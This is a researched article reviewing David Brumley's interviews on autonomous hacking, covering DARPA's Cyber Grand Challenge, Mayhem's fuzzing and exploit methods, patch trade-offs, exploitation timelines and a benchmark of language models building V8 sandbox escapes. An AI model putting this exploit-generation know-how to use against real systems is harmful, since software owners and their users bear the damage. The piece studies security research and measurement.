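# David Brumley's interviews on autonomous hacking

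## Who is David Brumley, and where has he spoken about autonomous hacking?

David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies whether computers can break into software, and repair it, without human help. He co-founded ForAllSecure, which developed a program called Mayhem. In August 2016, Mayhem beat six other machines in a hacking contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up to test the idea. Since November 2025, he has been Chief AI and Science Officer at Bugcrowd, a company that recruits outside hackers to look for flaws in its customers' systems. Podcasters and reporters have interviewed him about autonomous hacking for ten years, and for most of that time he was selling a product that did some of it.

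### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it.

Brumley gave an example in April 2020 on *Decipher*, a podcast from the security firm Duo Security. ForAllSecure had just found a zero-day in a routine that calculates the sine of an angle, in code that Sun Microsystems wrote in 1995. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can sometimes take over the program. Brumley was surprised by where the flaw was, according to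 the transcript in Security Boulevard, *Decipher Security Podcast With ForAllSecure CEO David Brumley* (2020). Cars, planes and graphics software all rely on that routine, and the flaw had been there for 25 years.

Capture the flag, or CTF, is a hacking contest. In some CTFs, players solve separate puzzles and earn more points for harder ones. In others, every team runs the same set of programs, attacks its rivals' copies and defends its own. DEF CON, a hacker conference held each summer in Las Vegas, hosts an attack-and-defence contest that Brumley likes to compare to the Super Bowl.

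### From Stanford to Bugcrowd

After a mathematics degree at the University of Northern Colorado, Brumley began his career as a defender, working as a computer security officer at Stanford University from 1998 to 2002. He handled thousands of incidents there, according to the biography in SC Magazine's *Bringing Autonomy to AppSec*. On *Category Visionaries*, a podcast about company founders, he described one in which an intruder used a zero-day to get into machines across the campus. One of them was google.stanford.edu, Google's first home, and Brumley had to switch it off. In the transcript Brett published in *From Research to Reality*, he traces his research to that period, when, he says, attackers kept winning even though defenders had the code, the staff and the money. He wanted to know whether a computer could learn to find zero-days as the best hackers do, so that the owners could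 fix them first.

Brumley earned a master's degree at Stanford and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he later won tenure and directed CyLab, the university's security institute. AI Engineer's *David Brumley*, a conference biography, lists his research subjects as the analysis of compiled programs, automatic exploit generation and reverse engineering. It also credits him with founding picoCTF, a hacking contest for students. Around 2010 or 2011, his group published a paper in which a computer produced working exploits for off-the-shelf programs. The founder of a security company mocked it online, and the argument lasted three or four months. Brumley still thinks the critic missed the point, but he concedes that the limitations the critic listed were real and that the group knew about them.

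Brumley co-founded ForAllSecure in 2012. Bugcrowd names Thanassis Avgerinos as the other founder. Tkacik, in *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*, a university profile from July 2016, also includes Alex Rebert, the graduate student who led the contest team. The $2 million prize from DARPA became the company's seed money. Brumley says the company then lacked direction for about eight months, until the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked for help protecting ships and planes. Much of the early interest, from the Pentagon and from abroad, was in using Mayhem for attack, and he says the company did not want that business.

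CyberScoop interviewed Brumley about a two-year contract under a Pentagon programme named Voltron, and ForAllSecure later announced a Defense Department contract worth $45 million. The commercial version of Mayhem went on sale in 2019. Investors put in at least $36 million, including $21 million in a single round in 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*.

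The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security, after its product. Bugcrowd (2025) announced on 4 November 2025 that it had bought the firm, but did not disclose the terms. All 11 employees, including Brumley, joined Bugcrowd. By then Mayhem Security also supplied developers of large language models with practice environments, in which a model learns by running, breaking and testing real software. Brumley's company therefore sells in the market he discusses when he talks about what language models can learn about hacking. He is also a venture partner at the investment firm Rain Capital.

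### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Brumley talks about DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in nearly every interview. DARPA had earlier run races for self-driving cars, and in 2014 it announced this similar contest for computer security. Mike Walker, the official in charge, had played in and organised CTFs. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that more than 100 entrants registered. Seven got through the qualifying stage and competed on 4 August 2016 in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom, alongside DEF CON.

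DARPA sent each machine a series of programs in compiled form, as processor instructions without the source code that programmers write. The agency had written the programs for the contest, along with a simplified operating system to run them on, so nobody could win by bringing a tool that already worked on Linux or Windows. Mayhem therefore won in what Brumley has described as an artificial environment, and the company spent the following years adapting the technology to real systems.

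A machine had to find a flaw in a program, rewrite the program to remove it, and decide whether to deploy the new version. It also had to prove that the flaw mattered. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), the transcript of an interview with two security engineers, Brumley explains that a machine did this by showing it could control a rival's processor, though it did not have to do any damage. DARPA called this a "proof of vulnerability". He recalls that the agency avoided the word "exploit" because it did not want headlines about government-funded exploit development.

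The contest ran for about 95 rounds of roughly five minutes each. Rebert sets out the scoring in an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast, Vamosi, in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. For each program, a team's score depended on

- how many of its six rivals it managed to exploit,
- whether any rival exploited it, and
- how well its copy of the program still worked, with points lost if a patch broke a function or slowed the program by more than five per cent.

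Patching also took the program offline for the next round, during which it earned no points. DARPA shared every team's patches with all the others, so a careless patch gave attackers a clue. Mayhem therefore left some flaws unpatched.

No one could intervene during the contest. The machines had no network link to the outside, and a robot arm carried discs of game data to the officials. Brumley told the podcast that "humans made zero decisions". The strongest evidence for this is that Walker refused to let the team restart Mayhem when it stopped submitting patches and attacks partway through. He said that neither the hardware nor DARPA's software had failed, and that an autonomous system must be free to fail. According to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Mayhem was out of action for about half the contest.

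Mayhem won despite the stall. *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2016), published in *Fortune* three days later, reported that it took first place and $2 million without human intervention. Rebert credits a large early lead and a quirk of the rules. Rivals exploited fewer than half of the programs, so a machine that sat idle and patched nothing kept most of its points for speed and function. The win is good evidence that Mayhem found and proved flaws faster than its competitors in the early rounds, but poor evidence that it could run unattended for a working day. Brumley's 2018 article reports the victory but doesn't mention the stall. Mayhem later played in DEF CON's contest for human teams and lost.

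Brumley said in 2019 that DARPA spent a total of $60 million on the challenge. He gave the figure again, as "about 60 million", on *Category Visionaries*.

### The interviews

ForAllSecure or Bugcrowd was involved in several of his appearances. The Security Ledger's *Spotlight Podcast* (2020) carried a notice that ForAllSecure had sponsored the episode. Cloudflare TV (2021), the internet company's own channel, featured him for half an hour during a week of programmes about founders. Brumley names Cloudflare as a customer, and Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, published in *Wired* in June 2020, opens with a Cloudflare engineer trying out Mayhem. In June 2026 Brumley appeared with Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, in a company webinar, which Infosec Conferences' *Bugmageddon* (2026) lists for the 25th. Bugcrowd later summarised the webinar on its site.

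Other hosts stated no such tie, including those of *Open Source Security*, where he gave the $60 million figure; *Cybersecurity Unplugged* (2021); and *DevOps Chat* (2019), a podcast for software teams. But ForAllSecure republished the *Open Source Security* and *Decipher* transcripts on its own site as marketing material.

Some of the interview dates have to be inferred. Episode 255 of *Enterprise Security Weekly* mentions the flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, that became public in December 2021. The programme ran the interview again in June 2024, as Metacast's *Bringing Autonomy to AppSec* (2024) shows, so his comments there on the state of the art are older than the later date suggests. *Category Visionaries* puts the company's funding at $38 million, so that conversation took place after the 2022 investment. In *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, a written interview for the news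 site TechNadu, Pandagle introduces him as a Bugcrowd executive and asks what 2026 will bring.

| Date | Programme or outlet | His post | Subject | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Carnegie Mellon news, Tkacik | CEO of ForAllSecure, professor, director of CyLab | The coming contest | His university was the publisher |
| Undated, after the 2016 win | CyberScoop | CEO of ForAllSecure | The Voltron contract | None stated |
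| Mid-2019 | DevOps Chat | CEO, professor on leave | How Mayhem tests software; government and private buyers | None stated |
| June 2019 | Open Source Security | CEO, professor | The contest; Mayhem's methods and limits | None stated; ForAllSecure republished the transcript |
| 19 February 2020 | The Security Ledger | CEO | Machine learning in software testing | ForAllSecure sponsored it |
| 24 April 2020 | *Decipher*, transcript at Security Boulevard | CEO, professor | Secure software; teaching students to attack | None stated; ForAllSecure republished the transcript |
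| June 2020 | *Wired*, Simonite | CEO | Mayhem's use by the military | None stated |
| 28 July 2021 | Cybersecurity Unplugged | CEO | Finding flaws; legal barriers to automatic repair | None stated |
| 17 December 2021 | Cloudflare TV | CEO, professor | His work as a founder | The host was a customer |
| About early 2022 | *Enterprise Security Weekly*, listed by SC Magazine | CEO, professor on leave | Fully autonomous software testing | None stated |
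| 2022 or later | *Category Visionaries*, Brett | CEO | His life, the company and its sales | None stated |
| Around the end of 2025 | TechNadu, Pandagle | Chief AI and Science Officer, Bugcrowd | AI agents and human oversight | None stated |
| 25 June 2026 | Bugcrowd webinar | Chief AI and Science Officer | The flood of flaws that AI finds | His employer hosted it |

Sponsorship does not make a statement false, and much of what Brumley says about the contest matches accounts from Walker, Rebert and reporters. His business claims are harder to check. He told *Category Visionaries* that the number of customers roughly doubled each year and that he could recall none cutting back on Mayhem, but he was selling the product and is the only source for both claims. His remarks about Mayhem's limits deserve more trust because they could have lost him sales. In 2019 he told *Open Source Security* that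 Mayhem dealt mostly with memory errors in C and C++ programs and never reached every part of a program's code.

His change of employer raises a similar doubt, because Bugcrowd sells the work of human hackers together with automated testing, and Brumley now argues that the two belong together. But he did not adopt this view to suit Bugcrowd. He told Tkacik in July 2016, before Mayhem had won anything, that automated bug-finding would not replace people. He repeated the point to *Wired* in 2020, according to SoS-VO's summary of the article, *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

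ForAllSecure also produced *The Hacker Mind*, a podcast that Robert Vamosi hosted from July 2020 to November 2023. Several episodes deal with Brumley's contests and teams, but no episode description names him as a guest, although a few name no guest at all. Episode 2 features a member of the Carnegie Mellon hacking team that Brumley mentors, and episode 29 features Megan Kearns of CyLab, talking about picoCTF. In episode 3, on the Cyber Grand Challenge, the guests are Rebert and two colleagues, whom Vamosi introduces only as Tyler and Ned, and Brumley does not speak. The explanation of the scoring and the story of the stall therefore come from those three guests, not from Brumley. They were members of the winning team speaking on a podcast that their own company paid for, though they were frank about how close they thought they had come to losing.

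## What does he say machines can do at machine speed, and was he right?

Brumley (2018) argued in a conference talk abstract, *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, that software security had to become fully autonomous because people attack and defend too slowly. He expected systems like Mayhem to change the field within a decade. In June 2019 he gave a more specific goal of a system that detects a flaw, fixes it and deploys the patch in under a minute. He explains the method most fully in *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley*, ForAllSecure's transcript of his *Open Source Security* interview.

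### How Mayhem finds and fixes a flaw

Mayhem runs a compiled program on an input, records which parts of the code that input reaches, and uses the record to generate the next input. It does this in two ways, fuzzing and symbolic execution.

A fuzzer makes small changes to old inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code. Each try takes almost no computing time, so it can make a great many. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, writes a formula for the decisions the program makes, and solves it for an input that would send the program down a different path. Suppose a program crashes only if four bytes of its input match one particular number. A fuzzer guessing at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance on each try, while symbolic execution can work out the number from the comparison in the code. But the formula grows with every decision, so symbolic execution is slow on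 large programs. Brumley compares it to the turtle in a race, slow but methodical.

Mayhem runs fuzzing and symbolic execution at the same time, and each passes its results to the other. Brumley writes in his 2018 article that fuzzing found 67 per cent of the bugs Mayhem discovered in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and symbolic execution found 33 per cent. He adds that this split understates what symbolic execution contributed, because it often got past a difficult condition and the fuzzer then found the flaw in the code beyond it.

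A crash does not show that an attacker could do anything useful. A crash was enough in the contest's qualifying round, but one of Mayhem's developers told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the final required more. To score there, a machine had to leak secret data from memory or control both the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and one other register.

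Mayhem then repaired the program in two ways. It added general safeguards whether or not it had found a flaw, and when it had, it also added a safety check to the flawed code. Meanwhile, it had been generating regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. It ran these tests on each candidate patch, measured how much the patch slowed the program, and chose which version to deploy, if any.

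Brumley's best evidence that the first half of this process works on ordinary software is a study of 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem ran on each program for five minutes. It recorded 2.6 million crashes, traced them to 13,875 new bugs, and for 250 of those bugs wrote exploits that gave an attacker a command line. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. He also says the study took three years of processor time. At five minutes per program, that is possible only if each run used about eight processors.

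### False positives and unchecked code

Mayhem also misses a lot. Brumley once ran it for five minutes on "clear", a tiny program that blanks the screen, and it reached only 33 per cent of the code. In the same time it reached 67 per cent of Perl, a full programming language. He was baffled until he saw that parts of "clear" run only when certain environment variables (settings a program receives from the operating system) change, and that Mayhem was varying one of them but not another. It could not have found a flaw in the code it never reached, however long it tried the same kind of input.

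Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and similar limits apply to most questions about what software does. Brumley argues that a tool must therefore either check all the code and accept false positives, or report only flaws it has demonstrated and leave some code unchecked. He prefers the second, and Mayhem gives the developer an input that triggers the failure and a command to reproduce it. His interviewers, who had handled flaw reports at the software company Red Hat, recalled false-positive rates as high as 99.9 per cent and days wasted on flaws that did not exist, so they had good reason to agree.

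On that basis, Brumley claimed "zero false positives" in 2019 and again in 2020. The claim is fair if a positive means a reproducible failure, but much weaker if it means a vulnerability. A working exploit proves that a bug is a vulnerability, but in the Debian study Mayhem produced one for fewer than 2 per cent of the bugs, and the totals don't show how many of the rest were harmless.

Brumley rejects static analysis but passes quickly over its advantages. It can examine the parts of "clear" that Mayhem never ran, and it works on software that nobody can safely test. Brumley says he turned away companies whose only way of testing a program was to install it on a vehicle and fly it. A static analyser could at least have examined their code. Brumley, who was selling a competing product at the time, is more persuasive when he complains that a salesman for these tools has to find at least one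 flaw in any customer's code, so the business rewards over-reporting.

He is just as dismissive of formal proof, the mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. He calls himself a heretic at Carnegie Mellon, where he says the official line is to use better programming languages and prove programs safe. "No one ever is going to do that," he said, except perhaps people who work on nuclear weapons. He cares about whether a system survives an attack.

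Turing's result does not rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, the core of a small operating system, but the work took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Given that effort, Brumley was right about the average programmer. He was wrong to dismiss better languages along with proof. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors, the kind Mayhem was built to find, had dropped from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in languages that prevent such errors.

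His comments about testing time are also in tension. According to Security Boulevard, in 2020 he mocked the idea that a five-minute scan could match attackers who spend hundreds of thousands of hours. Yet five minutes per program was enough to find 13,875 bugs in Debian. Short tests evidently find many flaws, but no test, short or long, can show that none are left.

### When does a patch pay?

Finding a flaw did not always make it worth fixing in the Cyber Grand Challenge. In each round, DARPA multiplied the three parts of a program's score: availability, from 0 to 1; security, which was 2 if no rival exploited the program and 1 if any did; and attack, which rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the team exploited. A simplified calculation shows when a patch was worth the round it cost. It leaves out the attack score, which doesn't depend on whether a team patches its own copy. Let *n*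 be the number of rounds left, *p* the chance in each round that a rival exploits the unpatched program, and *a* the availability after patching. The expected scores are

- without a patch: *n*(2 − *p*)
- with a patch: 2*a*(*n* − 1)

With 20 rounds left and a 25 per cent chance of attack in each, an unpatched program earns 35 points on average. A patch that doesn't reduce availability raises that to 38. A patch that cuts availability to 0.9 lowers it to 34.2, so the team would do better to leave the flaw alone. The table gives the chance of attack per round above which patching earns more points than not patching.

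| Rounds left | Patch costs no availability | Patch cuts availability to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 24% |
| 20 | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 40% | 56% |

The calculation assumes that the patch works, that the risk stays the same from round to round, and that rivals learn nothing from studying the patch. Mayhem had to estimate the risk. Rebert told Vamosi that if Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, it treated the flaw as one that other machines would find too. It also watched for crashes in its own programs, a sign of an attack. And it sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs harmlessly, to get them to waste a round on patching. One team patched everything and, according to Rebert, did not do as well.

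Brumley is right that businesses make the same decision when they weigh a patch against its effect on performance, but the contest's penalty for being hacked was unusually small. A team whose program was exploited lost half of that program's points for a five-minute round, while a company that loses its customers' data cannot recover that quickly. If an exploit took away ten points instead of one, every threshold in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and patching would nearly always be worthwhile.

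### Automatic repair since 2019

Brumley made his longer forecast in the same 2019 interview. Kurt Seifried, one of the hosts, suggested that autonomous security might take as long to mature as self-driving cars, and Brumley agreed that 10 to 15 years was about right. He said people would be able to buy a self-defending computer system by then. That puts the deadline for his forecast between 2029 and 2034.

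In April 2020 Brumley told *Decipher* that automatic patching had turned out to have no real market. He blamed lawyers, an obstacle he had not expected. Licence agreements could forbid customers to test a product independently or change it, and a customer who patched a flaw anyway could lose the supplier's support. He insisted that the technology itself was "very robust". He was still discussing legal barriers on Cybersecurity Unplugged in July 2021, though the episode notes describe Mayhem as a machine that applies patches in real time.

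Licences are an obstacle, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because open-source licences let anyone change the code and so would not have stopped Mayhem from patching Debian. Brumley had said a year earlier that most organisations lacked even basic automated tests. Without tests, a company has no quick way to tell whether a machine's patch has broken its software.

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used open-source software and so avoided the licence problem. Its teams combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing. At the final in August 2025, DARPA reported that the seven systems had found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. Patches took 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

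This is strong evidence for Brumley's view that machines can find and repair flaws in real software. But the process took 45 minutes, not under a minute, and that doesn't include the time needed to persuade people to install the patch.

Brumley is cautious about the results. In the June 2026 webinar that Bugcrowd summarised, he cited the contest as evidence that AI is better at attacking than at repairing. He said AI-written patches tend to be spot fixes, whereas a human engineer would fix the underlying problem. If a program copies data unsafely in twenty places, a spot fix adds a check to the one place where someone found a bug, while an engineer might replace the copying routine everywhere. The criticism also applies to Mayhem, which in 2016 patched the spot where it had found a bug, although it added general safeguards as well.

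He also complained about people who use AI to find vulnerabilities and never check the results, which turn out to be "what we would call slop". He had made the same argument in 2019 about false positives from static analysers. In February 2020, he told The Security Ledger that the challenge was to keep up with the machines. He was right about that early, and the problem has grown. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

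### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

Slow repair matters most if attackers are fast. Bugcrowd's summary of the webinar says, without giving a source, that the time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 53 days in 2024 to 8 hours in 2026.

The figures probably come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig created, according to Tom's Hardware. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, gives the site's average for 2024 as 53 days, an exact match. The average for 2026 fell from 1.6 days in March, when Jericho (2026) criticised the site in *Zero Day Clock*, to minus 23 hours in August, when Gerlach wrote. Eight hours in June would fit between the two.

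*The Signatories*, which explains Zero Day Clock's method, shows why the comparison is unreliable. The site measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the first confirmed attack. It leaves out flaws with no confirmed attack, about 98.5 per cent of those published since 2018. The data for recent years are also incomplete. By June 2026, the average could include a flaw published in January 2024 and first attacked more than two years later, while the longest possible delay for a flaw published in January 2026 was five months. Later attacks on flaws published in 2026 will raise that year's average.

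The site and Gerlach both admit this bias, but Gerlach wrongly argues that it can't turn a positive average negative. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw ten days before publication, another on the day itself and a third 100 days afterwards. The average is 30 days, but until the third attack happens, the average of the attacks so far is minus five.

Jericho, who works on a competing commercial database, adds that the official records often lack the actual date a flaw became public. A wrong date can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while his database listed 89.

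Other measurements give very different results. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. That figure is probably too high, because the catalogue records when officials listed a flaw, and attackers may have started much earlier. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that the company's own sensors recorded attacks on 36 per cent of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and on another 27 per cent within a week. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 put the share within a week at 71 per cent for the third quarter of 2026.

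Most flaws never attract a confirmed attack. Markovic reports that Google had seen attackers use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But attackers can act quickly. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, Google saw a group exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use language models to work out from patches which flaws they fix, much as Mayhem's rivals could study its patches in 2016.

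Owners are far slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Moody's research reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). So Brumley's worry about slow repair is well founded, even though the 8-hour figure is too unreliable to plan around.

A major flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, tested this in October 2026. AI discovered the flaw, as Brumley had hoped machines would, but the danger came afterwards, while people were still repairing it. Booth (2026) reported in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details leaked online and attempted exploits surged as researchers raced to patch it.

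## What work does he leave to people?

In 2019 Brumley's long-term goal was to leave people very little work. But he conceded on *Open Source Security* that the products then on sale, including his own, "do best when you have developer participation", according to ForAllSecure's transcript. He wanted tools that did not need help from the programmers who had written the code, so that buyers could test a supplier's compiled program themselves and hold the supplier responsible for its flaws.

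In his 2018 article, Brumley had already given hackers a lasting role. He credits people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. A hacker senses which part of a program looks tricky, and the machine then tries everything there. People also invent new kinds of attack, such as the timing attack, in which the time a computer takes to answer reveals something about a secret. A machine looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find, so a person had to think of timing attacks before the machine could look for them in every program in the world.

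In April 2020, Brumley gave the shortage of talented hackers as a reason for automation. He told *Decipher* that better tools could find the flaws that a "professional red teamer", someone a company hires to attack it, would find. But in the same interview, which Security Boulevard transcribed, he said that attackers bring human creativity. Around the end of 2025, he told Pandagle that AI is "only able to be smart about things it's been trained on", while people adapt to problems no one anticipated.

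From 2018 to 2025, Brumley held that full autonomy was the goal and that people and machines would work together in the meantime. His view changed in 2026, in *What happens to research when AI starts solving problems*, an essay for his employer, Bugcrowd. He writes that bug finding is "now just plumbing" and that AI agents run the fuzzers, write the exploits and test the patches. The researcher's job, in his account, is to choose the question, decide what counts as evidence and work out what a result means beyond the one program. He admits that this is hard to accept for people who, like him, spent years learning to do the work by hand. He also treats the limits of AI as an open research question, which is more cautious than what he told Pandagle.

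His separate reason for keeping people involved is that someone must answer for the outcome. He told Pandagle that people should set the scope of what an AI agent may do, and that the agent should ask before doing anything critical. The need for accountability would remain even with better models, because it doesn't depend on people being more capable than them.

### The stall in the Cyber Grand Challenge

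Brumley's 2018 list leaves out noticing that the machine has gone wrong, a job that mattered a great deal in 2016. His colleagues Tyler, Ned and Rebert told Vamosi about watching Mayhem stall.

Tyler said the team first noticed that Mayhem had sent no network traffic for a round. It normally sent something every round, even if only a fake attack to confuse its rivals, so sending nothing meant a fault. It sent nothing in the next two rounds either. The team could not touch the machine, but they could read its temperature and power use, which showed that it was still computing something. Meanwhile, DARPA's broadcast was replaying the early rounds to the audience, and its presenters kept asking Rebert how it felt to be winning. Ned remembered some of the team being close to tears.

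The team never established the cause. Officials told them that Mayhem was sending data for rounds that had already ended, which the game rejected. Tyler suspected a failing disc in the main database machine, or data building up faster than Mayhem could process it. Ned said the team had never rehearsed for that long. He thought it was an ordinary fault that engineers would normally have diagnosed and fixed.

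DARPA's published data show that Mayhem gained little from the later rounds. *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) calculated that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points and come third. Mayhem won with 270,042. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round figures shows that Mayhem led the idle machine by 11,701 points after the first 30 of the 96 rounds, slightly more than its final lead of 11,542. In the last 58 rounds, Mayhem never outscored it. The idle machine's total is probably a little high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked on its unpatched ones.

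fuzyll says Mayhem was inactive for about the last 30 rounds, while the press report put it at half the contest. The scores can't settle the matter, since a machine that works hard and finds nothing earns the same as an idle one.

Brumley told Pandagle that Mayhem won because it could check its own work, while its rivals deployed broken patches. That may explain Mayhem's early lead, but although it checked its patches, it did not detect that its messages were arriving too late to count.

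### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem went straight on to DEF CON's own contest, as the first machine the organisers had ever invited. *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, episode 4 of ForAllSecure's podcast, tells the story through Rebert, Tyler, Ned and a fourth player, Eyre. Three of them, Tyler, Ned and Eyre, played for the winning team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), which is the Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley mentors. Tyler and Ned had also worked on Mayhem.

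Mayhem came last of 15 teams. Vamosi says in the episode that it scored 73,000 points to PPP's 133,000 and finished only 300 behind the next team. The official results from LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, list 72,047 points for Mayhem and 113,555 for PPP, with Mayhem 1,321 behind the 14th-place team's 73,368. LegitBS had recalculated the scores after finding that its system failed to re-run attacks in later rounds, so Vamosi may have used figures from before the correction.

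Brumley called Mayhem competitive and said it beat some of the teams on two of the three days. LegitBS confirms that it was often ahead of human teams, and Rebert remembers it being second or third from last for much of the contest. The narrow gap in the final scores is weaker evidence that Mayhem was competitive, because DEF CON used the Cyber Grand Challenge's format that year, and if it also used the same scoring, even an idle team would have earned many points.

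Tyler said the comparison was unfair to Mayhem in two ways. First, the Cyber Grand Challenge had about 100 programs, mostly easy or of medium difficulty, while DEF CON had a dozen at most, all very hard. That took away the machine's advantage of scale. Second, DARPA was afraid of leaking flaws in its own contest software, so it had LegitBS write a separate version, which nobody had much chance to test with Mayhem.

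Each team received a record of the network traffic that reached its programs, which it could use to learn how its rivals' attacks worked. The new version mistakenly swapped the sender and receiver in this record, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. PPP's players noticed and swapped them back. Mayhem couldn't detect an error in the rules of the game, so Rebert spent much of a night changing its code, after which it found a few more crashes. Mayhem finished last, even with help from people, whom the organisers had allowed on its team by relaxing the rules.

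The contest was also unfair to the human teams in some ways, because they had to learn DARPA's simplified operating system, which Mayhem's makers had studied for two years. But PPP had that knowledge too. Teams could copy each other's patches, at the risk of installing a hidden back door, and Tyler says PPP was happy to copy Mayhem's because he knew Mayhem didn't plant back doors.

Mayhem did get ahead of PPP once. Eyre recalls that George Hotz, who became famous at 17 for unlocking the iPhone, found a bug and complained that it looked annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, Mayhem used the same bug to attack PPP. In what seems to be the same case, Tyler says the bug let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. Mayhem used the byte to alter a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong values to its variables. Those values then gave Mayhem a second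 way into the program. Brumley tells a similar story in his 2018 article as an example of machine precision.

Ned argued in the same episode that machines are good at finding flaws, but people are needed to work out how to exploit them because the techniques change every year. This example does not fit that division of labour neatly, since a person had found the flaw and the machine finished the exploit first.

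### What have models found since?

Brumley's statement that AI is smart only about what it has trained on is wrong if taken literally. Models now find flaws that nobody had reported, so no description of them could have been in the training data. Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs*, a summary of a 2026 talk by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, lists a critical flaw in the publishing system Ghost and several remotely exploitable ones in the core of Linux. Bugcrowd itself cites Anthropic's figure of 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos model in a single version of the Firefox browser.

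A looser reading is easier to defend. The flaws in Carlini's talk were SQL injections, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and buffer overflows. Both types are decades old, and a model has plenty of examples to learn from. To refute the looser reading, a model would have to invent a new type of attack, as someone did with the timing attack. But few human hackers do that either. When *Decipher* asked Brumley in 2020 whether Mayhem had found any new types of bug, he said no, because theory already covered the types well.

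Brumley helped produce some of the best evidence on how far the models have come. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether nine models could turn 41 known flaws into working exploits. The flaws were in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and confines its data to an isolated area of memory called a sandbox. For each flaw, the models received a description and the patch, and had three attempts of up to 300 steps. The table shows, for four of the models, how many of the 41 flaws they took to each stage.

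| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released at the time, cost an average of $204 per attempt. Three attempts at all 41 flaws would come to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who fully exploits the version of V8 in use.

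Brumley opened his 2018 article with a hacker named Loki, whom he considered the best in the world. Loki had won $145,000 at a 2016 contest by breaking into Chrome and two other browsers, and Brumley wanted to program computers to do the same. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws, but Loki also had to find his, without a patch to show him where to look.

Finding a flaw can now take very little skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini, suggested looking at add-ons for the website software WordPress, especially those that manage files. Otto chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use, and followed the instructions without knowing what many of the terms meant. The flaw he reported lets an attacker use a logged-in administrator's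 browser to make changes the administrator never intended. An outside security firm confirmed it within 24 hours.

This is strong evidence against Brumley's 2018 view that people supply the intuition about where to look, because Gemini supplied most of it. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, since the flaw was of a well-known type. It was also a single attempt, and a reporter who had found nothing might not have written about it.

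### The case for human hackers

Brumley's strongest example of work for people is what he calls an "app-intent" flaw, where the code runs exactly as written but defeats the app's purpose. He imagines a shop that gives each buyer of a present a link to send to the recipient. If someone posts the link on social media, any stranger can claim the present. Nothing crashes, and a tool can't detect the problem without being told what the shop meant to allow.

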